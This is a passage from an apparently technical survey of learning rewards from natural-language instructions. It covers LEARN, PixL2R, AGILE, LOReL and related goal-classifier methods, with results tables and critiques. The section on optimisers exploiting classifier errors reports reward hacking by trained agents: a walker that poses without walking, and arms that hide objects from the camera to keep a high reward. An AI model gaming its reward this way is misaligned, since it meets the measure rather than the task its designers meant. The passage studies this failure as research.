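2. Otherwise the reward is the average probability that a planner, trained beforehand to carry out formulas, assigns to the demonstrated actions. Suppose the robot fetched a pear before going to the tree. The formula "eventually reach the tree" accepts this trajectory, but a planner with that goal would rarely make the detour, so a formula that includes the pear scores higher.
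3. A second network tries to reconstruct the sentence from the parser's internal representation, which discourages the parser from ignoring parts of it.

The researchers tested the parser on 1,000 sentences generated from a hand-written grammar and 1,000 descriptions of the same demonstrations by people who had not seen the sentences or the formulas. The table compares the two ways of training the full parser with a parser trained on the correct formulas, which existed only for the generated sentences. Iterative maximum likelihood treats the parser's best-scoring formulas as correct and trains on them.

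| Measure | Trained on formulas | Policy gradient | Iterative maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences: formula accepts all demonstrations | 94.7% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Generated sentences: planner succeeds | 36.7% | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| Generated sentences: formula equivalent to the correct one | 91.3% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Human sentences: formula accepts all demonstrations | – | 79.3% | 83.3% |
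| Human sentences: planner succeeds | – | 43.3% | 31.8% |

Wang and colleagues call the parser competitive with the supervised one, which holds for the first two rows but not for the third. Accepting a demonstration is a lenient test. For a command to keep returning to both the flag and the orange, one version of the parser wrote a formula that requires only the flag or the orange. Every correct demonstration satisfies it, but so does a robot that never touches the orange. The planner's success rate is also a poor measure of the parser. The supervised parser wrote the correct formula more than 90% of the time, but the planner succeeded in only 36.7% of cases, so most of the failures came from the planner. More demonstrations helped, raising the share of equivalent formulas from 2% with three per sentence to 14% with seven.

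The results on human sentences are almost as good as those on generated ones, although people used 266 different words and the grammar only 44. But the human sentences were also shorter, averaging 8 words against 18, and they described what a robot had done instead of telling it what to do. The researchers left negation out of their logic because people hardly ever produced sentences that needed it, so the parser could not represent "avoid the blue room". People giving a robot orders may well use negation more often than people describing what it did.

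### A closed vocabulary of tests

The logic that Wang and colleagues used has three objects, three landmarks and a test for moving closer to each object, and the parser has to express the meanings of all 266 words with these. The other systems also have to express commands with a few predefined symbols. DRAGGN has two goal templates, and the parser of Williams and colleagues has two spatial relations. In the block task, "everything except the red blocks is in the bin" is a single proposition, NR, so a programmer had to define "non-red" before the network could learn the words for it.

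A richer logic lets people combine the existing tests in more ways but doesn't add new ones. If someone asks for the warmest room, DRAGGN still has to output one of its templates with one of its arguments, while the grammar-based parser can at least return no parse. Language models later made it possible to generate code for a missing test on request.

Gopalan, Rosen and colleagues proposed learning symbols from demonstrations and then mapping language to them. They note that mapping language directly to a robot's movements also avoids hand-built symbols but needs far more data.

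## Rewards for following instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, 2017–2020

Unlike the planners in Cleanup World, an agent that learns a video game from the screen has no model of what its actions do. Starting in 2017, researchers used written instructions to reward such agents along the way to a distant goal. They tested this mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game.

### A game with a distant first reward

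The player earns no points until getting a key in the first of the game's 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to get it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. Walking off a platform or touching the enemy is fatal.

Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward only about once every half a million actions, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). The deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, had beaten humans at about half of the Atari games but scored 0 on this one after 200 million frames.

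The game also suits instructions because a person can describe the route to the key in a few short sentences, most of which refer to something visible on the screen.

### A checklist of commands

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a list of English commands, beginning with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". When a neural network classifies the latest frames as fulfilling the current command, the agent receives a small extra reward and moves on to the next one. Work on Windows help articles had guided reinforcement learning with natural language instructions eight years earlier, though the researchers, then at Stanford, believed they were the first to do so. They were perhaps the first to do it with deep networks on Atari games.

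Kaplan and colleagues first tried extra rewards without any language, on the game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Hand-written code located the ball and the paddle, and the agent earned a reward for keeping the paddle under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. After 12,000 training iterations it had more than three times the score of an agent without these rewards. The other agent had caught up by 36,000 iterations and was playing better after 100,000. They explain that Breakout already rewards every broken brick, and that staying under the ball works less well in later rounds, when the ball moves faster than the paddle can. Another possible reason is that the paddle reward, which was not potential-based, changed which policy was best.

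To detect when the agent had completed a command in Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers trained one network to turn a pair of frames into a vector of ten numbers, and a recurrent network to turn a command into another. Training pushed the dot product of the two vectors above zero if the frames fulfilled the command and below zero if they did not.

Suppose each list had only two entries, and the list for the frames was (2, −1). If the list for "climb down the ladder" is (1, 0.5), the dot product is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the command counts as complete. If the list for "get the key" is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 − 1 = −3, and that command does not count as complete. The researchers preferred the dot product to cosine similarity, which also divides by the lists' magnitudes, because several commands can fit the same frames and the division would lower each command's score.

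The researchers played through the game several times and saved the frames. A program then labeled each frame by searching it for known images of the player and the objects to determine which of 18 commands it fulfilled. This produced 15,000 training frames, plus 3,000 validation frames from a separate playthrough. The researchers wrote the list of commands by hand, with 60 entries for eight rooms, 21 of them for the first room.

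After 10 million frames of play, the agent scored 500 points. The other algorithms whose scores the researchers could find at that stage scored between 0 and 76. After 60 million frames, the agent scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the best agent on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because the other agents had no instructions. The leaderboard doesn't list how long its agents trained. The best score they knew of, 6,600 points, came from an agent that used an exploration bonus and no language and trained for 100 million frames. After 10 million frames, that agent had gone as many rooms deep as theirs. They did not have the computing budget to train their own agent for 100 million frames.

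It is also hard to tell how much the language contributed. In an early trial, the researchers simply rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked locations in the first room, and it averaged 400 points and regularly got out of the room. They report no run of the full list of commands that used the hand-written code to check whether the agent had completed each one. That would have been the natural control, since the code had produced all of the network's labels.

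The network would be more useful than the code if it recognised commands in places the code did not cover. To test this, the researchers retrained it without frames from the second room, and its error rate stayed close to zero. However, the validation frames came from all the rooms, so a few mistakes in the second room would barely have changed the total. The ladders and other objects in that room also appear elsewhere in the game. The result is some evidence that the network can judge a familiar object in a new position.

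The design avoids a common failure in which the agent collects the same reward repeatedly, as the bicycle-riding agent did by riding in circles. Each command gives a reward only once, and then the next command replaces it.

### Rewards from action counts

A method that needs a program to label every frame saves its user little work. In 2019 Prasoon Goyal, Scott Niekum and Raymond Mooney, at the University of Texas at Austin, published LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), a method that learned from descriptions by ordinary people. Mooney had worked on the English parser for the keepaway project fifteen years earlier.

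LEARN evaluates whether the agent's actions so far resemble those of someone following an instruction, not whether the agent has completed it. Goyal describes the procedure in his dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*.

The team cut recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge into short clips and paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe what the player did. This produced 6,870 free-form descriptions, such as "climb up of the laddar and go the left".

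The program picks two random moments in a clip and calculates the share of time steps between them that the player spent on each action. These shares form an action-frequency vector, which is an input to the network. If the player spent 60 of 100 steps moving left, 10 jumping and 30 standing still, the vector has 0.6 for left, 0.1 for jump, 0.3 for no action and 0 for every other action.

A network then learns to classify pairs of vectors and descriptions as related or unrelated. The related pairs come directly from the data. The unrelated pairs combine a vector with a description of another clip, or a description with a random vector. The team compared three language encoders and chose between them on validation data: a pretrained sentence encoder, a recurrent network on pretrained word vectors, and a recurrent network with no pretraining.

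While the agent is learning a task, the program keeps a running vector f of all its actions in the current episode. The network gives the probability p_R that f is related to the instruction and the probability p_U that it is not. The potential is the difference:

φ(f) = p_R(f) − p_U(f)

This is always between −1 and 1. At every step the agent receives

R_lang = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

multiplied by a weight λ and added to the reward for the task. Suppose the network gives "related" a probability of 0.6, so φ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The agent then takes a step to the left, as instructed, and the probability rises to 0.7, which makes φ 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.196. If its next action brings φ back down to 0.2, it receives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.202.

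The signal weakens as an episode goes on, because each new action changes the shares less. A first jump raises the share for jumping from 0 to 0.1 on the tenth step, but only to 0.005 on the two hundredth.

### Results on fifteen tasks

The team trained agents on 15 tasks in various rooms rather than on the whole game. Each task had a fixed start and a fixed goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Mechanical Turk workers described a reference run of each task, which gave three instructions per task. The agents trained for 500,000 time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm. The team repeated the training ten times for every instruction and compared the results with agents that received only the task reward.

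Agents with LEARN successfully completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. The team reported this as a 60% improvement, but the difference is 69%. They also reported a 30% speed-up, because agents with LEARN reached 903 successes after 358,464 steps, 28% fewer than the 500,000 taken by agents without it. LEARN made learning significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and slower on one. The final policies with LEARN were significantly better on eight tasks.

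The averages combine tasks with very different results. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) shows curves for two tasks. On one, agents without LEARN had about 6,000 successes and those with it almost 12,000. On a harder one, even the agents with LEARN had fewer than 100. If these figures are right, the easy task alone contributed 400 of the 626 extra successes in the overall average, so the percentage is a poor measure of the gains on the other 14 tasks. The count of 11 improved tasks is better evidence that the method works.

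The experiment doesn't show that the agents benefited from the meaning of the instructions, because it compared them only with an agent that had no language reward. When Branavan and colleagues gave their Civilization II player a scrambled manual, much of the gain remained. The equivalent test here would give an agent an instruction for a different task. Without that test, it remains possible that any reward for repeating certain actions helps an agent explore, for example by making it hold a direction long enough to climb a ladder.

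LEARN had trouble with the word "jump", probably because action counts represent it poorly. The player presses the jump button briefly, so the action takes up a small share of the clip, while "left" or "down" means holding a direction for many steps. The counts also discard the order of the actions and everything on the screen. With the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", an agent earns as much for jumping in an empty corner as for jumping over the skull, provided that it moves left often enough. Goyal suggests that the method works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, so an agent taking the right actions is usually interacting with the right object.

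Cao and colleagues replaced LEARN's action counts with a sequence of 15 frames from each clip to preserve the order of events. Their agents averaged about 1,760 successes, compared with about 1,500 with LEARN, although their classifier was less accurate (67% compared with about 82%).

### The proof and the end of the episode

Goyal states that LEARN's rewards leave the best policy unchanged and that the supplement to the 2019 paper contains the proof. Two features of the method raise doubts about this claim, but only one matters.

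LEARN's potential depends on the agent's past actions, whereas the shaping theorem assumes a potential that depends on the state. This difference doesn't change the ranking of policies, because the shaping rewards along a trajectory cancel however the potential is calculated, and the record of past actions can be treated as part of the state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. Learning may still become harder, because the policy's input includes the screen but not the action counts, so the same screen can come with different shaping rewards.

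The main difficulty is a condition that Grześ set out two years before LEARN, that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. LEARN's published formula makes no exception for the last step, and nothing makes its classifier output the exactly equal probabilities that would bring the potential to zero there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a learned potential does not meet this condition by itself, so the designer has to impose it.

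Two runs show what can go wrong. Suppose death ends an episode, γ is 0.99, φ starts at 0, and λ is 1, the value in the sample command for Goyal's public code, *rl-learn*.

- One agent moves left and jumps, exactly as the instruction says, and hits the skull on the tenth step. Its φ at that moment is 0.9. It never reaches the goal, but it keeps 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.81.
- Another agent takes a hundred steps, many of them waiting for the skull to pass, and reaches the goal with φ at 0.3. The task reward is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and the leftover potential adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.11. The total is 0.48.

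The shaped reward gives a higher return to the agent that dies. If the final potential were set to zero, the returns would be 0 and 0.37, and the ranking would be correct. Invariance therefore holds for LEARN only if the training code sets the final potential to zero, or if every episode is long enough for discounting to make that potential negligible.

It is unclear how much this affected the experiments. Most agents with LEARN reached the goal more often, so the leftover evidently did not seriously harm them. Their slower learning on the one remaining task could have had other causes, such as a misread instruction.

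The leftover potential may even have helped. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that with a final potential of zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, even if the agent did nearly everything right. Its method therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the theorem's guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Some of LEARN's speed-up may come from the same source, in which case an implementation that satisfied the theorem would show a smaller gain.

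### From action counts to camera images

LEARN counts discrete actions, so it cannot run on most robots, whose movements are continuous. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with video, which also captures the order of events and the state of the scene, which the counts left out.

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine or closing a window. They covered 13 tasks involving nine objects, with 100 scenes per task, most of which had several objects on the table. An instruction can identify the right object, which an agent rewarded only for success might have to find by trying each one.

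Each of the 1,300 scenes has one video of the robot doing the task. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task. Most mention only the object that the robot handles, so any description of a task could go with any of its 100 scenes. Some are vague or wrong. For the same task, one worker wrote "Close the door" and another wrote "Open the door".

The network takes video from three cameras, because the arm can hide an object from one of them. It processes the frames in order with a recurrent network and combines the result with an encoding of the description. To make an unrelated pair, the program usually matches a video with the description of a task that uses another object in the same scene. Otherwise the network could classify pairs by whether the described object, such as a button, is present, regardless of what the robot does to it.

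During training the agent's movement is always unfinished, and it is hard to tell from a few frames whether the robot is heading for the button or the tap. The researchers therefore replaced the related/unrelated classifier with a network trained to predict a score whose magnitude grows with the portion of the video shown. The target is 0.25 for a quarter of a matching video and 1 for all of it, and −0.25 and −1 for a mismatched one, so an early misjudgement produces only a small error. The score serves directly as the potential φ, with the same shaping formula as before.

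The team trained agents on three new scenes per task, 39 in all, for 500,000 steps each. They kept only the 16 scenes in which Meta-World's hand-designed reward led to significantly more successes than a reward for success alone. They reasoned that the other scenes were either easy enough without help or too hard to learn with any reward in the available time. The results therefore cover only scenes where a good dense reward is known to help.

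On these scenes, adding the language reward to the sparse reward gave significantly more successes (p = 0.007). Adding it to the hand-designed reward helped as well. The team tested variants of the network only in this second setting:

| Reward | Mean successful episodes | p-value against hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward only | 79.4 | – |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
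| PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| PixL2R, word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| PixL2R, frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| PixL2R, one camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| PixL2R, trained as a classifier | 102.0 | 0.64 |

The 60% gain over the hand-designed reward is impressive because people had already tuned that reward for these tasks. Goyal and colleagues suggest the tuning was imperfect. Success was still rare. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so each agent played at least 1,000, and even with PixL2R it succeeded in no more than about 13% of them.

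The variants suggest that the network needed little understanding of language. Ignoring word order did not hurt performance, since "green" and "button" identify a task in any order. An analysis of the network's sensitivity to single words found that it relied mostly on the names of objects, and on verbs such as "open" mainly where an object allowed two actions. The researchers warn that these results depend on the simple descriptions in their data.

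Their explanation for the frames is less convincing. They say that ignoring the frames' order removed the gain because the network could no longer tell which way the robot was moving. But the last frame alone doesn't show the direction either, and it worked well. Averaging all the frames may instead have blurred the last one, which matters most because it shows where the arm is now.

PixL2R has the same problem at the end of the episode. The paper cites Grześ in support of the guarantee but does not mention his condition, and the network's score is supposed to be highest when the robot finishes. The leftover is probably less harmful here than in a game where the player can die early. When it is large, the robot has usually just earned the real reward too, and after 500 steps at a discount of 0.99 the leftover has shrunk to less than 0.01.

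Building the dataset took more work than collecting its 520 sentences. To make the 1,300 videos, the team trained a separate agent for every scene, using the hand-designed rewards that language was meant to replace. They point out that human demonstrations could have been used instead, and that one trained network can help with many later tasks. Those tasks must involve similar objects and words, however. All the test scenes were new arrangements of the 13 training tasks, and the team left new combinations of objects and actions to future work.

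## Learning to recognise when an instruction has been carried out, 2018–2021

LEARN and PixL2R rewarded an agent for behaviour that resembled what an instruction described, but the game or simulator still checked whether the agent had completed the task. A goal classifier is a learned model that replaces this check. It receives a state and a sentence and outputs the probability that the state satisfies the sentence. The training program calculates the agent's reward from this probability. The Stanford agent for Montezuma's Revenge used a network in a similar way in 2017, but a hand-written program supplied all the network's labels.

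In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that can. But reinforcement learning takes far too many episodes for a person to judge each one, so a classifier learns from a sample of judgements.

The simplest reward is 1 if the classifier's probability of success is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability, which gives the agent some guidance before it succeeds. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, this reward rises from −2.3 to −0.9, while the simple reward stays at 0. In both cases the agent has no other reward, so the theorem on shaping does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same when the classifier is wrong.

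Examples of success are easy to collect, but there are countless ways to fail, and a classifier trained on only a few of them may give a high score to an unfamiliar failure. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for single tasks without language. They drew the examples of failure from the agent's current behaviour, so the classifier kept training on whatever behaviour the agent had found.

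### Training the classifier against the agent

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, applied the same idea to instructions. Their method is called Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples (AGILE). It starts from a fixed set of examples, each of which pairs an instruction with an image of a state that fulfils it. The examples contain no actions. Training repeats four steps:

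1. The agent receives an instruction and acts. The program stores the states it passes through, each paired with the instruction, in a buffer of 100,000 pairs.
2. The program draws equal numbers of pairs from the examples and from the buffer. It labels the examples positive and the agent's states negative, and trains the classifier to tell them apart.
3. At every step, the agent earns 1 if the classifier's output for the current state is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
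4. A standard policy gradient algorithm called A3C updates the policy with these rewards.

Suppose the instruction is to put a red circle north of a blue square. Early in training, the classifier may reward a red circle on any side of the square, and the agent may learn to put it on the east side. These states then fill the buffer of negative examples, so the classifier learns to score them low and keeps rewarding only circles north of the square.

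### Successes labelled as failures

Once the agent puts the circle on the north side, those correct states also enter the buffer as negative examples. If a state makes up a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones, the best possible classifier outputs p/(p + q). Suppose one correct arrangement makes up 1% of the positive examples for its instruction. Early in training, when the agent spends 0.01% of its steps in that arrangement, the output is 0.99. When a competent agent spends 2% of its steps there, the output falls to 0.33 and the reward stops. These false negatives make the classifier less accurate, and the policy then gets worse.

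To correct this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the agent's states by the classifier's output and use only the lowest-scoring share ρ as negatives, because the highest-scoring states are probably successes. The best value of ρ was 25%, which discards three quarters of the states. With larger values, training started faster but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. The best value probably depends on how quickly the agent can finish. Episodes lasted 30 steps, so an agent that completed the task in seven or eight steps and then stayed put would spend about three quarters of the episode in correct states.

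If ρ is too small, the program also discards near misses, which are the most informative negatives. The researchers recommend tuning ρ for each task, but tuning requires a measure of success, which users of this method lack.

### Results in a grid world

The AGILE experiments used a 5-by-5 grid where the agent can carry circles, triangles and squares of three colours. The first task had 990 instructions about spatial relations, generated by a formal grammar. They were structured expressions rather than English sentences, and the main network had one module per word, connected in the same structure as the expression.

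AGILE learned this task more easily than an A3C agent trained on a hand-written true reward function. The A3C agent reached 99.9% once it was also trained to predict from recent states whether a reward was coming, a common aid when rewards are sparse. AGILE reached 99.5%, so its learned reward was about as good as the true one. A version of AGILE with a recurrent network that read the instruction as a plain sequence reached 97.5%.

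The researchers suggest that the classifier's early mistakes helped. During the first 20 million steps, its false positive rate was 20–50%, depending on ρ, so the agent earned rewards for states that were only partly right. As the classifier improved, it rewarded fewer of these states. This plausibly explains the advantage over plain A3C, but they did not test it separately.

AGILE needed many examples. It reached a 60% success rate with 8,000, and its best result took 130,000, or about 130 per instruction. The agent did as well on the 10% of instructions that the researchers held out as on the rest. The held-out instructions were new combinations of words from a small, fixed vocabulary.

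In the second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into one of nine shapes, such as a line or a snake, sometimes in a given colour. The 36 instructions have about 390 million correct goal states, of which the classifier saw 100,000. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent succeeded in 58% of episodes overall, 92% when the grid contained only the four blocks it needed, and 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

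That 58% comes from the best of ten training runs, and the researchers chose the run by the classifier's reward. A policy that exploited the classifier's errors would also earn a high reward. But a user without a reward function would have to choose the same way, so the figure fairly represents what such a user might get.

AGILE still needed a program that encoded what the words mean, because the researchers produced the example arrangements with a generator that had to contain a definition of every shape. They note that people could label images instead.

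### Reusing the classifier after a change

Like the reward functions for Cleanup World, a classifier describes only the result, so it should remain valid when the environment changes. To test this, the researchers made all red squares immovable after training. Most instructions could still be carried out. For example, an agent told to put a red square north of a blue circle could move the circle instead.

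On instructions that mentioned a red square, the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the classifier and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised the rate to 69.3%. The agent recovered a little over a third of what it had lost, without any new examples. This supports the idea that the classifier's rewards can help the policy adapt, but it is unclear whether the remaining gap came from the classifier or from the difficulty of unlearning old behaviour, which further training on the true reward would have shown.

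### The cost of false negatives

Bahdanau later co-wrote *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much harm mislabelled successes do in BabyAI, a grid world with simple English-like instructions. A classifier learned to tell complete demonstrations from the agent's own episodes, and rewarded the agent at the end of each episode. In one condition, the researchers used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the classifier's negative examples, but never gave that reward to the agent.

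This removal is only a diagnostic, because it requires the true reward. For practical use, the researchers proposed pairing each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen instruction. An episode that succeeds at "go to the yellow key" will almost certainly fail at "go to the red ball", so the negative label is nearly always correct. But the swapped instruction may name an object that isn't in the room, so the classifier could learn to check only whether the object is present. They therefore added a second classifier, which learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

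The table gives success rates with an eighth of the demonstrations that an agent needs to solve each task by copying them.

| Task | Copying demonstrations | Classifier, no correction | Successful episodes removed | Instructions swapped, second classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 90.8% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object by its location | 95.9% | 90.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
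| Put one object next to another | 77.9% | 80.8% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

False negatives appear to be the main weakness of this kind of training, since without a correction the classifier was no better overall than simple copying. The paper states that removing successful episodes solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations, but 93.1% falls short of its own 99% criterion. Żołna and colleagues call AGILE's filter a heuristic but did not compare their method with it.

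Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. They estimate the share of successes, η, and subtract their expected contribution from the classifier's training loss. Suppose η is 0.3, and the average loss for labelling a state negative is 2.0 for successes and 0.1 for failures. The average over the agent's states is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.67. The method measures the 2.0 on the expert's successes and subtracts 0.3 × 2.0, leaving 0.07, the part due to failures.

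Xu and Denil tested this correction on robot tasks without language. As a simulated arm learned to lift an object, the uncorrected classifier still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on but gave other demonstrations of the same task lower and lower scores, evidently because it had memorised irrelevant details. The corrected classifier recognised both throughout. The method's weak point is η, which should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose its value by trial.

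### A classifier trained on captioned robot recordings

AGILE trained for 500 million steps on its first task, which is impractical on a physical robot. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduced Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning (LOReL), which trains a classifier entirely on existing recordings.

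LOReL's classifier receives the image at the start of an episode, the current image and a command, and outputs the probability that the change between the two images fulfils the command. The starting image lets it interpret commands such as "move right", which depend on where the robot began. The earlier parser that Williams and colleagues trained on Cleanup World also learned from states before and after a task, but it needed hand-written tests on objects, whereas LOReL works on camera images.

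The recordings need not show good behaviour, because each caption describes whatever happened between the first and last frames. Those two frames and the caption form a positive example. For the real robot, the researchers also paired any frame from the first quarter of an episode with any from the last quarter. This mislabels some examples but gives well over a hundred positive examples per episode.

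One kind of negative example pairs a command with frames from an episode that has a different caption. The other shows the correct frames in reverse order, so that a drawer closing is a negative example for "open the drawer". A language model pretrained on general text turns the command into a vector, and the researchers did not train this model further.

To act, the robot also needs a model that predicts future images from its actions. The researchers trained this model on recordings without using captions. In simulation, the planner samples 200 sequences of 20 actions, predicts the final image for each and scores it with the classifier. It then samples new sequences resembling the best 10%, and after three rounds the robot carries out the best one. The real robot planned only five actions at a time and then looked again.

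### Results in simulation and on a desk

The simulated data consisted of 50,000 episodes in which a robot arm moved at random near a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. A program wrote the captions from the true positions of the objects. LOReL succeeded 56% of the time across six tasks. An agent that imitated the recorded actions scored more than 25 percentage points lower, as expected given that the actions were random. The same planner scored about 30 points lower than LOReL when given a picture of the goal instead of a sentence, even when it used a better measure of visual similarity than pixel distance. When it compared pixels, it tended to match the position of the arm and ignore the object.

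The researchers then reworded the commands. Nine volunteers supplied some of the new versions, such as "Spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". The table compares LOReL with the same network trained without the pretrained language model.

| Command | LOReL | Without pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
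| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

The classifier was trained only on captions written by a program, so its ability to handle the volunteers' wording must come mostly from the pretrained model. Luketina and colleagues had expected in 2019 that such models would help with paraphrase.

The simulated data later became a benchmark for imitation learning. In *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that their method, using camera images, scored 53.3% on the training commands and 49.0% on human wording. They did not compare it with LOReL's planner, which did about as well in 2021, scoring 56% and 46%, although the test conditions may differ.

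For the real robot, the researchers reused 3,000 episodes that another project had recorded while a robot was learning tasks at a desk. Mechanical Turk workers wrote two captions for each. After the researchers removed episodes in which workers saw the robot do nothing or could not tell what it was doing, about 1,600 remained. The robot then carried out five commands with ten trials each:

| Command | LOReL | Without reversed frames |
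|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

The success criteria were lenient, since the drawers started slightly open and had to move only an inch, and any movement of the stapler counted. The researchers compared LOReL only with reduced versions of itself on this robot, so the 66% shows that the method can work but not how it compares with other methods.

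Reversed frames mattered for commands that required moving something, because without them a classifier can learn to recognise the named object and ignore what happened to it. In simulation, where the scene never changed and there were far more episodes, leaving out reversed frames lowered performance by only one point. Keeping the episodes in which nothing seemed to happen reduced the robot's average to 26%, so the captions needed cleaning before they were useful.

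### Example goal states or captioned behaviour

AGILE needs pictures of finished tasks, which can come from any source, and nobody has to demonstrate the task. However, the agent must then practise for a very long time in an environment where it can safely fail. Nair and colleagues' method needs no further practice, only recordings that already contain the relevant behaviour and people to describe each one in a sentence.

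The recordings limit what the robot can learn. The two most common captions for opening the left drawer appear 241 times in the cleaned data, while the equivalent captions for the right drawer appear 95 times. This may partly explain why the robot opened the left drawer more than twice as often as the right. AGILE's designers, by contrast, could decide how many examples each instruction got.

Neither classifier can be used to check how an agent reached a state, as instructions like "close the drawer slowly" and "avoid the blue room" require. The Brown group's temporal logic could express the second of these. In the same years, other researchers tried learning rewards from whole demonstrations, which keeps more of this information but requires someone to perform the task.

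### How an optimiser exploits the errors

A false negative withholds a reward that the agent has earned, but a false positive does more damage because the agent seeks out states with high rewards and returns to them. Singh and colleagues explain that an agent can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the classifier may wrongly output success. They argue that a fixed classifier avoids this only if its negative training examples cover the entire state space.

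Xu and Denil show what this looks like with a reward model trained on states with known rewards:

- A simulated walker took up a walking pose and stood still.
- An arm that had dropped its object moved its gripper out of the camera's view and continued to receive a high reward.
- An arm that was supposed to stack blocks hid all the objects from the camera.

To fix this, they added a second classifier that recognises states similar to the annotated ones and cancels the reward in all others. In the lifting task, the reward then stopped as soon as the gripper left the picture.

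Singh and colleagues instead had the robot show its user, at regular intervals, the state with the highest score since the last question, and the user said whether it was a success. Asking about the states the classifier was least certain of worked less well, because those are not the ones an agent exploits. With 25 to 75 questions per run and one to four hours of practice, real robots learned to place books on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object.

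AGILE's filter instead discards these high-scoring states from the negatives, on the assumption that they are successes, so a failure that the classifier scores highly can escape correction. But Bahdanau and colleagues found that false positives increased when ρ was too large and the filter discarded too few states. The mislabelled successes left among the negatives probably harmed the classifier more than the extra failures helped it. The filter should still work best when most of the agent's high-scoring states are successes.

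Training on more examples does not necessarily help. When Żołna and colleagues trained a classifier only on expert demonstrations, paired with correct and swapped instructions, the agent's success rate at putting one object next to another fell from 97.9% with an eighth of the demonstrations to 53.1% with all of them. They suspect that the agent exploited the classifier, which had not been trained on the agent's own behaviour. The second classifier, for unfinished demonstrations, raised the rate to 99.6%.

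LOReL's classifier also never trains on the results of its own planner. But the planner searches only a few hundred short action sequences, and its image predictions come from a model trained on recorded behaviour. Both probably keep the planner closer to familiar states than months of simulated practice would. Researchers measured the harm from false positives in language rewards more directly from 2023.

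## Inferring rewards from demonstrations paired with instructions, 2018–2020

Demonstrations record the route to a goal, which goal classifiers ignore. The Cleanup World system had already used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn from commands paired with demonstrations, but it could only choose among tasks that a programmer had listed. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups used images, sentences and demonstrated paths to train neural networks that produce the reward directly.

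### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. A reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including the demonstrated one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by looking for a probability distribution over whole paths. Of all the distributions that agree with the demonstrations on average, they took the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences of its own. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path ζ with total reward R(ζ) is then

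p(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

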